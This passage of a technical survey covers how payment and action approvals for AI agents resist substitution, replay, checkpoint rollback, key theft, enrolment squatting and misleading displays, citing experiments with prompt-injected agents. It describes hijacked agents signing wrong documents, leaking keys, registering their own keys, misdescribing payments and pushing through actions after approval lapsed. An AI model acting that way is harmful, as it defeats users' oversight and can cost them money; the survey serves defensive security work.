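Suppose the 200-dollar payment is for an order from the supplier's online shop. Under AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the supplier first signs the checkout, a document that lists the goods and the price. The agent takes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The user reviews the order there and signs two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the supplier and the payment mandate to the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash of the supplier's signed checkout. If the attacker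 swaps in a different order, its hash won't match the one in the mandates, and the supplier has to reject it.

The supplier signs the checkout, so the agent can't invent a price. This also avoids most of the encoding problem. The checkout travels as a JSON Web Token, a signed string of text that everyone passes on unchanged, so all parties hash the same characters without first converting the document to canonical form.

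AP2 also covers purchases made while the user is away, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below 100 dollars. The user signs an "open" mandate containing conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandate with its own key, and the shop checks that the purchase meets the user's conditions. An open mandate is a standing grant, so an attacker who controls the agent can buy anything the conditions allow.

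The specification tells agents not to use an open mandate for another purchase unless the seller has rejected the previous one. A hijacked agent can ignore that instruction, so the companies that check the mandates have to track purchases themselves. Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference software applies a spending limit to the running total only if the company using it stores past purchases and adds them up. Without that step, two payments that were each below the limit both went through.

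AP2 otherwise rejected every binding attack in the tests. It stores an amount as a single whole number, which leaves nothing to cancel out, and it identifies payees by ID, so a misleading display name can't redirect the money. But AP2 also lets a shop accept mandates signed by an agent provider on a trusted list instead of by the user. The user's key then no longer protects the payment, and an attacker who took over the provider's signing system could approve purchases for its customers.

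The card industry is working on the same problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to find out what the consumer authorised an agent to do.

### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit isn't limited to purchases. Siddique (2026), a member of the team behind it, describes how it enforces policies on agents while they run. The project accepted its approval design, Architecture Decision Record 0030 (ADR 0030), in June 2026. The software hashes the complete action, ties the approval to the hash, and uses up the approval when the action executes. It refuses the action if any check fails, and it doesn't count a language model's output as human approval.

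Kodathala and colleagues call this the strongest outside design they tested. When they changed an action after approval, the toolkit reported a mismatch and refused to run it. Adding a hidden recipient changed the hash. The main weakness in how the toolkit ties a signature to an action was the number format, which can only cause false refusals.

ADR 0030 doesn't include the approver's own signature. The toolkit records that someone approved the action, but a bank or a court has to trust the computer that kept the record. An attacker who took over that computer could write approvals without any user's key. ADR 0030 therefore prevents substitution but lacks the protection against forgery that Agent Step-Up and SUDP get from the passkey.

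*EP Authorization Receipts* (August 2026) proposes a standard for this kind of signed record. Under the proposal, a person signs one exact action after their device verifies them, and other organisations can check the resulting receipt without trusting the agent's operator. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, which has not endorsed it.

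### Facts outside the signed request

A digest fixes only the contents of the signed request. If a user approves "run cleanup.sh" and an attacker then rewrites the script, the request still has the same digest, and the gateway runs the new contents. The redirected symbolic link in the tests of Agent Step-Up works similarly, as would a change to the account number listed under "supplier" in an address book.

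Santos-Grueiro distinguishes these outside facts, which he calls premises, from the details in the request itself. Some premises can become part of the request. For example, the user can sign a hash of the script along with its name, or the supplier's account number instead of the word "supplier". Others, such as whether an invoice is still the latest version, can change at any time, so he requires the service that carries out the action to check them at the moment the action takes effect.

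Santos-Grueiro's rule also requires a single approval to pass every check. For example, a user approves payment of version 1 of an invoice. The supplier then sends version 2, and the user approves that too but later withdraws the second approval. A careless system might check separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval matches the current invoice. Both checks pass because the first approval is in force and the second matches version 2, yet the user has no current approval for paying version 2.

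He tested such a check, called CommitGate, with coding agents that fixed bugs and then published their work. In twelve cases, someone withdrew permission to publish to the live system before the agent did so. The system published all twelve when it checked only that the software was unchanged, and none when it used the full check. In tests on other services, the check added less than a millisecond on average.

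## Why an old approval cannot be used again

A copied approval passes the signature check because the signed data, the signature and the public key are unchanged. An attacker who controls the agent could therefore submit the user's approval of the 200-dollar payment twice. To refuse the second request, the gateway needs something besides the signature, such as a clock or a record of earlier approvals.

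### Timestamps, nonces, counters and challenges

There are four common ways to recognise an old approval.

| Method | What the gateway stores | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device signs the current time, and the gateway refuses approvals above a certain age. | Nothing, but it needs an accurate clock. | A replay works until the approval is too old. |
| The device signs a nonce of its own, and the gateway refuses any nonce it has accepted before. | Every nonce it has accepted. | A replay works if the gateway loses the record. |
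| The device numbers its approvals, and the gateway accepts only numbers above the last one. | The last number for each key. | Genuine approvals that arrive out of order fail, and a replay works if the stored number goes back. |
| The gateway generates a random challenge, and the device signs it. | Every challenge that is still waiting for an answer. | A replay works if a used challenge returns to the store. |

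A counter needs the least storage but works poorly for agents, because an agent may have several approvals open at once. If the user signs payment 8 before payment 7, the gateway rejects payment 7.

Nonces and challenges are both random values. If a gateway loses its list of used nonces, it accepts old approvals again. Losing the list of open challenges is inconvenient but safe, because the gateway then refuses all approvals until it issues new challenges. SUDP and Agent Step-Up both use values that the gateway generates. A challenge requires an extra message before the user can sign, and the gateway has to limit how many are open so that an attacker can't fill its storage with requests.

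### How aiAuthZ combines a time window with a nonce

aiAuthZ uses both a timestamp and a nonce. Suppose the user's message "Pay the supplier 200 dollars" carries the time 12:00. Kodathala describes three checks, in this order:

1. The gateway compares the message's time with its own clock and rejects the message if the difference exceeds the 300-second window.
2. It recomputes the authentication tag and rejects the message if the tags differ.
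3. It tries to write the nonce to a shared store with a "set if absent" operation, which succeeds only if the nonce isn't already there. If the write fails, the gateway rejects the message.

A copy that arrives at 12:02 passes the first two checks, so a window alone would allow replay for five minutes. The third check rejects that copy. After 12:05 the first check rejects every copy, so the store can delete the nonce. Without the window, the gateway would have to keep every nonce forever.

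The store must keep the nonce for as long as a copy could pass the first check. If the gateway accepts timestamps up to five minutes ahead of or behind its own clock, a message that arrives at 12:00 may be stamped 12:05 and remain acceptable until 12:10. The store must then keep its nonce for ten minutes rather than five.

The gateway verifies the tag before it records the nonce, so someone without the key can't fill the store with invented nonces or use up the nonce of a genuine message.

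*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar nonce record to the signed mandates of AP2, the protocol for purchases by agents. In the paper's simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the replays, while the paper's own verifier stopped them all. Those results follow from the two designs, so the processing time is more informative. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second. At that rate, with a five-minute window, the record would hold about three million nonces, however long the service had been running.

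But the published pseudocode has a gap. It rejects mandates that are too old but not mandates dated in the future, and it deletes each nonce one window after first use. If a device's clock runs ten minutes fast and the window is five minutes, its mandates are still valid when their nonces are deleted, so an attacker can replay them.

aiAuthZ's nonce prevents a repeated message, but not a repeated payment. A hijacked agent could still request the 200-dollar payment twice on the strength of one verified message, subject to the policy's rate limit. In Agent Step-Up, the single-use value belongs to the approval of one payment.

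### Two requests at the same moment

An attacker can also send two copies of an approval at once. Suppose the gateway runs two worker processes, A and B, and each first looks up the nonce and then marks it as used:

1. A looks up the nonce and finds it unused.
2. B looks up the nonce and finds it unused.
3. A marks the nonce as used and pays 200 dollars.
4. B marks the nonce as used and pays 200 dollars.

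The attacker exploits the gap between checking for a nonce and recording it. An atomic operation closes this gap by doing both in one step that no other process can interrupt. The second worker to try finds the nonce already recorded and rejects the payment. aiAuthZ's "set if absent" operation works this way, and Agent Step-Up changes an approval's status from "approved" to "consumed" in one atomic step.

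All copies of the gateway have to share the same record. Two gateways with separate records would each accept the approval once.

### When to use up an approval

In SUDP, every attempt uses up the token, even one that fails. This rule is simple and holds on every path through the program. But the token isn't secret, so an attacker can submit it first with a meaningless signature and spoil the user's genuine approval. The attacker gains no money and could have blocked the payment anyway, but the user has to approve it again.

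aiAuthZ avoids this by using up the nonce only after the tag has passed its check.

It is safer for the gateway to mark an approval as used before contacting the bank and to handle retries separately. If it waited until the payment succeeded, the user wouldn't have to approve again after a brief failure at the bank. But the approval would remain usable while the payment was in progress, which would reopen the gap that simultaneous requests exploit. If the gateway crashed just after the bank had paid, the approval would still look unused.

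### Did the payment go through?

Suppose the gateway uses up the approval, sends the payment to the bank and then crashes or loses the connection. The bank may or may not have paid. If the gateway tries again, the supplier may get 400 dollars, and if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing. The gateway's own record shows only that it was about to pay, not whether the bank paid.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the payment. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of paying twice. This works only if the retry uses the same key, and a language model is a poor choice for generating that key.

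*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring an agent to a checkpoint can duplicate a payment. The experiment used the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. In the attack, the payee also controls a service that confirms receipts. After the transfer, that service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The runtime restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again. The model generates a new reference number when it rewrites the request, so the bank treats it as a new payment. The payment was duplicated in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one.

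A gateway can avoid this by deriving the key from the approval, which is the same on every attempt. If the payment also needs the user's signature and the record of used approvals wasn't part of the checkpoint, the restored agent has no unused approval to submit.

### When a restored copy makes an approval new again

In many agent runtimes, that record is part of the checkpoint. Kodathala and colleagues tried to replay approvals in their audit and could measure the result for seven approval mechanisms. In five of them (the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI), an approval was single-use only relative to the run's saved state. Restoring the state from before the action also restored the unused approval, so the action ran twice. The approvals had no nonce or expiry time of their own that a separate service could have checked. The other two mechanisms, CrewAI's tool-call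 hook and AutoGen's code approval, ask again for every call.

People often restore an agent to an earlier state to recover from errors or try a different approach, but a dishonest insider can do the same to reuse an approval. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, has the agent delete it, and rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the approval token again and no record of using it, so the employee directs it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. The experiment combines replay with substitution, because the token wasn't tied to a particular customer. If it had been, the employee could only have repeated the first deletion.

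The record of used approvals therefore belongs on the gateway, where the agent cannot access it. But operators also restore gateways from backups. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

Short expiry times limit the danger that restoring a backup will let an old approval be used again. If every approval expires within five minutes, the operator can keep the gateway closed for five minutes after restoring a backup, until all the old ones have expired. This doesn't work for standing grants. If the user allowed five payments and the agent has made four, an old backup may show all five as available, so the operator should cancel such grants and ask users to sign again.

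*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that recovery can bring used authority back. Researchers have paid little attention to recovery, and only 27 of the 435 works the survey covered had any rollback mechanism.

### One decision, several tokens

A payment can run twice even if each token is used only once. Suppose the user confirms a transfer once, the agent makes it with a single-use token, and the bank's reply gets lost. The agent requests the transfer again, and the system issues a second token for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay.

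Agents can repeat a request without an attacker prompting them. In 10,152 runs using three families of models and 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout and 24% after a delegation or restart.

The CapLease system keeps a permanent record of the action, the user's confirmation and the number of executions the user allowed. A second request for the same action under the same confirmation gets the existing record, not a new token. If the user wants to pay a supplier twice, they confirm twice. Before contacting the bank, CapLease marks the execution as "prepared" and fixes its idempotency key. After a crash, it resumes that execution with the same key.

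Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the system in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure. No action ran more often than the user had allowed when the receiving service respected the key, but duplicates occurred when the service ignored it. An ordinary server database with the same records gave the same protection, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token. CapLease took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

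They also report that SUDP failed every test in which an agent requested a second grant, but those tests allowed a new grant to follow from the same confirmation. Yu and colleagues specify that each new SUDP token needs a new signature, so the user would have to approve the payment again. A user might still do that, thinking the first attempt had failed.

### AID-Guard: keeping the approval locked until the outcome is clear

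Idempotency keys don't cover every retry. Suppose the network delays a payment request, the gateway treats it as failed, and the user approves a replacement with a new idempotency key. If the first request then arrives, the bank pays both.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps the approval reserved while the outcome is unknown. It first asks the payment provider what happened. If the payment went through, AID-Guard records the result. If it didn't, the provider has to cancel the original request so that it can't take effect later, which the paper calls a delivery fence. AID-Guard may release the reservation or allow one replacement only after that cancellation. If a provider can't give these guarantees, the approval stays locked until an operator or a separate check establishes what happened.

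The researchers tested this with the payment company Stripe, in its test mode. In each of 30 trials, they cancelled an unfinished payment, Stripe rejected later attempts to complete it, and exactly one replacement went through. In 30 more trials, they tried to complete and cancel a payment at the same moment. The cancellation won every time, so these trials did not test a close race in which the payment wins. In ten other trials, the system crashed after the cancellation but before recording it, and refused a replacement until it had checked with Stripe. None of these trials produced a duplicate payment.

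The protection can also expire. Resend, an email service in the same study, keeps idempotency keys for only 24 hours, so recovery has to finish within that time.

In an unoptimised prototype, a typical call took 6.8 seconds with AID-Guard and 2.9 seconds without it. In its strictest setting, AID-Guard also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed on the AgentDojo benchmark from 41 to 20 out of 48 for one model and from 42 to 25 for another. Of the 38 tasks that failed only with AID-Guard, 33 involved arguments that differed from the approved ones, and just one involved an approval that had already been used. This suggests that agents failed mainly because they had to predict their exact arguments in advance, and that strict single use had little effect.

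### A fresh approval of outdated facts

An approval can be out of date even if it is recent and unused. Suppose the user approves the payment at 12:00, the supplier reports at 12:01 that criminals have taken over its account, and the agent submits the approval at 12:02. The signature is valid, the nonce is unused and the five-minute window is still open.

The delay can be much longer if an agent stores an approval for later use. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines the code of production agents and traces how a user's single decision becomes a saved rule, which later calls can match by features such as the tool, the command or the project. A nonce does not protect against this, because the agent is supposed to reuse the rule.

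An agent may not notice that its approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, telling each model that it could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the approval or one of the conditions lapsed. Without a notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. With a notice, they did so in one run and zero runs respectively, but two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, still did so in 15 and 10 runs. Notices are useful, but the approval may lapse after the agent last checks, and an attacker who controls the agent can ignore them. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the service to check the conditions in the same atomic step as the action.

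Preventing the use of an old approval is difficult when one service records approvals and another makes payments, because neither can lock the other's data. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action and the current version of the data it affects. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same database transaction as the action. If the user withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the action can still run until the reservation expires, so the reservation's lifetime limits how outdated the approval can be.

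A shorter approval lifetime is safer but makes more genuine actions fail. With sixteen clients working on separate items on one cloud machine, 95.5% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and 99.95% within 300 milliseconds. A lifetime of less than a second is therefore enough in a fast system, but a user may need minutes to read and sign.

An agent can also make its own approvals outdated. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each of the five models requested two changes to a support ticket at once, and both were approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, so the second approval no longer applied. The agent framework LangChain still ran both changes, but the protected setup refused the second.

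Such checks can be too strict. When the policy tied approval to the whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read blocked an approved action. Before making a payment, the bank should check that the supplier's account is still the right one and that the user hasn't withdrawn the approval, but a new telephone number in the supplier's record shouldn't block the payment.

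## Where the user's key is kept, and who else can use it

An attacker who can make new signatures doesn't need to replay old ones. Nonces, expiry times and action digests therefore protect a payment only if nobody else can sign with the user's key.

An attacker who can read the key can copy it and sign anything, on any computer, for as long as the gateway accepts the key. An attacker who can only request signatures from the key can't copy it, but can get signatures while their access lasts. Either attacker can send 2,000 dollars to another account, because that takes only one signature.

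### Four places to keep a key

| Where the key is | Who can read it | Who can make it sign |
|---|---|---|
| a file or environment variable on the agent's machine | the agent, the programs it starts, and anyone who gets a copy of the file | the same people, from anywhere |
| a software vault | whoever controls the vault, and any program that receives the key from it | any program with a valid login to the vault, possibly including the agent |
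| a hardware module on the agent's machine | nobody, unless they break the hardware | any program with an open session, possibly including the agent |
| a passkey on the user's phone | nobody, unless they break the phone's protection or the passkey syncs to other devices | someone who has the phone and can unlock the passkey |

Many developers store keys in a file or an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Tools that an agent calls can usually read the same files as the agent, so a hidden instruction can make one of them read the key and send it out. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that the agent framework OpenClaw lost private keys this way in under five minutes after a single malicious email.

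Keys in files also leak without an attack on the agent. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them valid. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found credentials written directly into the code, documentation or settings of 107 skills, which are add-on packages for agents. In five skills, credentials leaked through leftovers such as command histories, temporary files and caches, so deleting the original file may not remove every copy. Most of these secrets are passwords and access keys for online services, but a signing key stored the same way would be just as exposed.

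A software vault encrypts keys and releases them only to programs that log in. This keeps keys out of configuration files and makes them easier to replace. But once a program has a key, anyone who can read that program's memory can copy the key. Some vaults avoid this by signing data themselves, although an agent with a valid login can still request signatures.

A vault that serves many users is also an attractive target. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models, disclosed in June 2024 that someone had accessed users' stored secrets without authorisation. The company advised users to replace their credentials, though the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders copied or used all of them.

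A hardware module generates a key inside a chip and never releases it. Programs send the chip data and receive a signature. Many computers contain such a chip, called a trusted platform module (TPM). The chip prevents the key from being copied, but it can't distinguish a request the user wanted from one caused by a hidden instruction.

### Hardware stops theft but not misuse

Sambrook and Sovio tested this limit with agents that sign documents. They gave three language models ordinary signing tasks and hid instructions in the files. The instructions told the agent to sign a different document, to sign an extra document before starting the task, or to print the private key. They ran 144 trials without the full defence and 144 with it.

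The trials without the full defence used two setups. For the attacks that requested signatures, the key stayed in a hardware keystore but every other check was switched off, and the agent signed the attacker's document in 18 of 108 trials. For the theft attack, the key was in an ordinary file, and the agent revealed it in 8 of 36 trials. In total, 26 of the 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded, compared with none against the full design.

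The theft attack failed against the full design because there was no key file to read, which would also have been true with the hardware keystore alone. However, the 18 unwanted signatures came from a key the agent could not read.

The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong document once in 24 trials and revealed the key in 6 of 12. The researchers had told every model to follow all instructions, so 18.1% isn't an estimate of the risk in normal use. They also excluded a fourth model because it had followed the hidden instruction in only one of 48 trials, which left almost no attacks for the defence to stop.

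The full design has five layers:

1. The user's software registers the agent and the keystore, along with the tools the agent may call.
2. Each conversation gets a session token, which in the tests lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures. It contains the user's exact request, recorded before the agent reads any outside material.
3. Fixed rules check the tool, the number of signatures left and the document's hash. They also check whether the agent has fetched web content during the session.
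4. A second language model judges whether the action matches the user's request.
5. The hardware signs the document.

The hash in the third layer stopped the signing attacks. Before the agent starts, the user's software computes the SHA-256 hash of the document to sign and registers it. If the agent later submits a document with a different hash, the keystore's software refuses within a millisecond. The agent has no access to the tool that registers hashes, so a hidden instruction can't make it register another one. Because the check compares two hashes, its outcome doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

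Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same method for payments. The user could register "200 dollars to the supplier" before the agent opens the supplier's invoice. This resembles approval by action digest, except that the user decides earlier and doesn't sign the decision. It therefore protects the user only while the attacker can't reach the registration tool. The study excludes attackers who take over the operating system, so its 0% result doesn't extend to the stronger attacker that Kodathala and colleagues assume, who controls the agent's whole machine.

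### When nothing can be committed in advance

Often the user can't register a hash because the document doesn't exist yet. If the user asks an agent to fix a bug and sign the result, the agent has to write the fix first. The system then prompts a person to confirm the signature and refuses if nobody answers in time.

The researchers tested this fallback with malicious tool descriptions that directed the agent to sign the wrong file. Without the fallback, one model did so in 26 of 30 trials and another in all 30. With it, neither model obtained a signature. The system refused the requests because they timed out while waiting for a person to review them, so the trials don't show how many a person would have approved.

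The second language model, the judge, can't replace that person. When the user had asked for "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", the judge on its own prevented the attack in all 60 trials. When the attacker's file was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge blocked nothing in 60 trials, and the attack succeeded about as often as with no judge. The judge receives the file's name but not its content, and the attacker can choose the name. Sambrook and Sovio keep the judge only because it reduces the number of requests people must answer.

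An agent can also bypass these checks if it can reach the key by another route. Git, which many developers use to record changes to code, can sign those changes through the same hardware module. If an agent with a command line can use the key that way, it gets a valid signature without any of the checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require separate keys for the agent and for the user's own tools.

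The attack tests used a software emulator of a hardware keystore, and the emulator has no protection against tampering. The system also passed its functional tests on a real TPM, but each signature took about a third of a second. When 20 agents signed at once, 67 of 100 requests failed because their session tokens expired during the wait. Such a chip is suitable for signing software releases, but not for a busy server that signs every request.

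### A passkey on a separate device

A passkey on the user's phone adds two obstacles. The key is on a machine the agent doesn't control, and the agent can't provide the touch that makes the phone sign.

The separate machine matters as much as the passkey. Kodathala and colleagues judge an approval by whether it is within the agent's reach, and they count a passkey on the agent's own machine as not independent of the agent. A small security key plugged into that machine is somewhat better, because an attacker can't copy the key stored on it or press its button. But malicious software can still send it a fraudulent challenge when the user expects to touch it for something else.

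Syncing can undo the separation without the user noticing. Many passkeys sync through a cloud account to all of the user's devices, so a passkey created on a phone may also be available on the laptop where the agent runs. WebAuthn includes a flag that shows whether a passkey can sync, so a gateway for large payments could accept only keys that stay on one device. The separation also disappears if the agent runs on the phone or can operate it remotely.

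Kodathala and colleagues treat a compromised phone as out of scope, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the passkey device controls the approvals. The phone made no measurable difference in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, but none of the attacks they tested compromised the display on the agent's machine. The reason to use a second device is therefore to protect against a stronger attacker, who controls that machine completely.

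### Who could have made this approval?

A user might deny approving a 2,000-dollar transfer that the gateway sent to a stranger. If approvals use a shared-key MAC, the gateway's operator can show a court a correct tag, but the user can reply that the operator made it with the same key. A digital signature rules out that reply, because the gateway holds only the public key.

Whether approvals use a shared key or a passkey matters more for evidence than for stopping an outsider. Kodathala and colleagues modelled a version of Agent Step-Up that replaced the passkey with a shared-key MAC, and checked it with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. The MAC version still tied each approval to one action, allowed each approval to be used only once and kept the agent from approving its own calls. It lost only the ability to prove an approval to a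 third party. A hijacked agent without the shared key cannot make a valid MAC tag, just as it cannot make a valid signature without the passkey.

A shared key must stay secret on the gateway too. aiAuthZ's gateway stores all its users' keys, encrypted under a master key that it also holds.

Kodathala chose MACs for aiAuthZ because they are faster and simpler to manage. He also wanted receipts that survive ordinary handling, so aiAuthZ prints each tag in a QR code. In his tests, which included compression, resizing, screenshots and cropping, an average of 94% of these receipts still verified. A digital signature over the image file failed whenever any of these steps changed the file. However, the receipts are durable because of the QR code, not the MAC. The code has room for a digital signature instead, which would make the receipt useful to a court as well.

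aiAuthZ also keeps a log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But an operator with full access can rewrite the entire log and recompute every hash. The change is detectable only if someone outside has a copy of the latest hash from before the rewrite. If each approval in the log also has the user's signature, the operator can delete approvals but can't invent them.

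A court still needs to know that the public key belongs to the user, and the signature itself can't prove that.

### Registering the first key

A gateway learns a user's public key through enrolment. If anyone can register the first key for a new account, the agent can do it before the user does. Kodathala and colleagues call this attack enrolment squatting:

1. An administrator creates an account for a user who has no passkey yet.
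2. The agent generates its own key pair and registers the public key under the user's name.
3. The agent requests a payment of 2,000 dollars and signs the approval with its own private key.
4. The gateway finds a valid signature from the registered key and makes the payment.

The gateway has the wrong key on record, so the attacker doesn't have to break the signature scheme, replay anything or change the payment after approval. When Kodathala and colleagues dropped the assumption of secure enrolment from their formal model, Tamarin found this attack, and the model could no longer guarantee even that the user's device had signed the action.

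Agent Step-Up's remedy is to close enrolment by default. To register a first passkey, a user needs a one-time token sent through a channel the agent can't read. Email is unsafe if the agent manages the user's inbox, and so is a text message that also appears on the agent's machine. An administrator could instead hand over the token in person or send it by post.

Keys added later need similar care. In SUDP, the user has to approve adding a passkey with an existing one. The 2025 edition of NIST's identity guidelines is less strict in some cases and lets a user who logged in with a weaker method add a stronger one. An attacker who has only the weaker login can then register a strong key of their own and take over the account.

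*On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (2025) describes how a user can add a key on a second device. The service shows a code on the first device, and the user types it into the second. If the first device is the agent's machine, the attacker can read the code and enter it on their own device.

NIST's *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management* describes adding a key as more sensitive than an ordinary login, because an attacker who adds one unnoticed may gain lasting access. It recommends notifying the user of every new key. An agent that controls the user's inbox can delete an emailed notice, so the notice should also go to the user's existing passkey device.

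### Keeping the bank credential separate

The bank credential needs protection as well as the user's signing key, because anyone who has it can pay without the user's approval if the bank accepts that credential alone. SUDP stores the two separately: the signing key stays on the user's device, and the custodian stores the bank credential in encrypted form.

The custodian encrypts all of the user's service credentials with one key, *K*. It then encrypts a copy of *K* for each enrolled passkey, under the key that the passkey device derives when the user approves a payment. The custodian uses that key to recover *K*, decrypts the bank credential with *K*, and then erases both keys.

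A copy of the custodian's disk is therefore useless without one of the user's passkeys. If a vault's unlocking key is kept on the same server, a thief who copies the vault also gets the key.

The protection is weaker under a standing grant. The user isn't there to touch the passkey for each payment, so the custodian has to keep the derived key until the grant expires. An attacker who breaks into the custodian during that time can recover every credential encrypted under *K*, not only the one the grant covers. This is another reason to keep standing grants short.

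The design also requires passkey devices that can derive such keys, which not all of them can.

### Lost phones, recovery and revocation

Someone who finds or steals the user's phone still has to unlock it before the passkey will sign. A more likely problem is that the user can't approve anything. In SUDP, losing every enrolled passkey also makes the stored credentials permanently unreadable, so the user has to get new credentials from the bank and every other service.

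The simplest precaution is to store a second passkey somewhere else. NIST advises services to encourage users to register at least two separate means of authentication, which reduces the need for account recovery.

Yu and colleagues suggest three kinds of backup: a recovery passkey, a second hardware device, or a key that the user's employer holds. They advise against a master key on the server, because anyone who stole it along with the server's data could read every credential. But each backup can also approve operations, so an employer with a recovery key can approve a payment as validly as the user, and the signature alone doesn't show which person used the key. The custodian should therefore record who holds each key and notify the user whenever someone uses a backup.

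A recovery procedure can also bypass this protection. If the gateway lets a user replace a lost passkey through an email link, an agent with access to the inbox can claim the passkey is lost and register its own key. Recovery needs at least the same protection as the first enrolment. A delay before the new key works would give the user time to object.

Revoking a key makes the gateway stop accepting it. In SUDP, a user who loses a passkey approves its revocation with another enrolled passkey. The custodian then deletes the lost passkey's public key and its copy of *K*, and re-encrypts the credentials under a new *K*. Standing grants that the user signed with the lost passkey stop working because the derived key they depend on no longer unlocks anything.

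But a thief may have copied the custodian's data before the revocation. If the thief can also unlock the stolen phone, they can still recover the bank credential from that copy. Re-encrypting the credential on the custodian doesn't help, because the bank still accepts it. The user also needs to get the bank to cancel that credential and issue a new one.

The gateway should keep the revoked public key, marked with the time of revocation, because auditors need it to check older approvals. That time should come from the gateway or an outside record rather than from the user. Otherwise a user who regretted a payment could claim their phone had been stolen the day before they approved it.

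## Genuine signatures on actions the user did not want

An attacker who can't copy the user's key, register a false one or replay an old approval can still ask the user to sign. For example, the agent requests a payment of 2,000 dollars to the attacker's account, the request appears on the user's phone, and the user touches the sensor. The gateway then makes the payment, because the signature is genuine and covers exactly that payment. The attack is easy to start because agents routinely request approvals.

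### Signed, seen and wanted

Zero-trust approval secures only the claim that the user's key signed the action, though people may also take a valid approval as evidence that the user saw the action and wanted it. If the page showed a different payment, the user signed something they never saw. Even when the page is correct, a user who touches the sensor out of habit may have seen the payment without wanting it.

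In their formal model of Agent Step-Up, Kodathala and colleagues separate the claim that the user's passkey signed a given action from the claim that the user approved it. The first depends only on secure enrolment. The second also depends on the page showing the same action that it asks the passkey to sign, and on the user deciding from the facts on the page, not from the agent's explanation. When the researchers dropped the assumption about the explanation, the Tamarin program found an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 500 to the attacker as "send 5 to alice". The user believes the description and approves, which produces a correct signature on the payment of 500.

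In a dispute, an auditor can run the gateway's display software on the signed record to find out what the page should have shown, but the signature doesn't prove that the page showed it. No protocol can verify that the user wanted the payment, because that fact isn't in the signed data. Designers can only make it easier for the user to notice an unwanted action before signing.

### Trusted display

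A passkey doesn't show the challenge it signs, so a user who reads a page written by the agent may approve an action that the page describes falsely. A trusted display is a description that trusted code writes from the action. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway writes this description from the stored record that it will later execute.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an address the attacker controls, and describes the email accurately except for that copy. A user who reads only the agent's description can't discover the second recipient. Agent Step-Up shows both recipients in the title of its display, warns that there are two, and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.

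Even a display built from the real action can mislead, because the agent chooses the values in it. Part of a value may be invisible or off the screen, an argument's name may look like one of the gateway's own labels, and two different actions may look the same. Agent Step-Up therefore reveals hidden characters, flags long values, shows each value's type and separates the agent's argument names from its own labels. Most runtimes leave this work to the developer. Of the ten that Kodathala and colleagues audited, only OpenClaw included a display that reveals invisible characters and limits length. The sample display in AP2, the protocol for purchases by agents, shows the payee's name, but the signed mandate identifies the payee by ID, so two payees can look identical.

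Showing only the main details is also risky. Kodathala and colleagues tested a display limited to payee and amount, like those on older bank devices. With a simulated approver that sometimes misses differences, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on this display and 6% on the full one. The limited display didn't show an injected email's subject, text or extra recipient.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies trusted display to agents that operate a web browser. Its software builds a description from the browser's pending action, shows it outside the web page, and refuses the action by default. The software runs on the same machine as the agent and doesn't produce a signature.

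An accurate display may still tell the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever code the script contains. Signing a hash of the script wouldn't help the user understand it.

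### Simulated approvers

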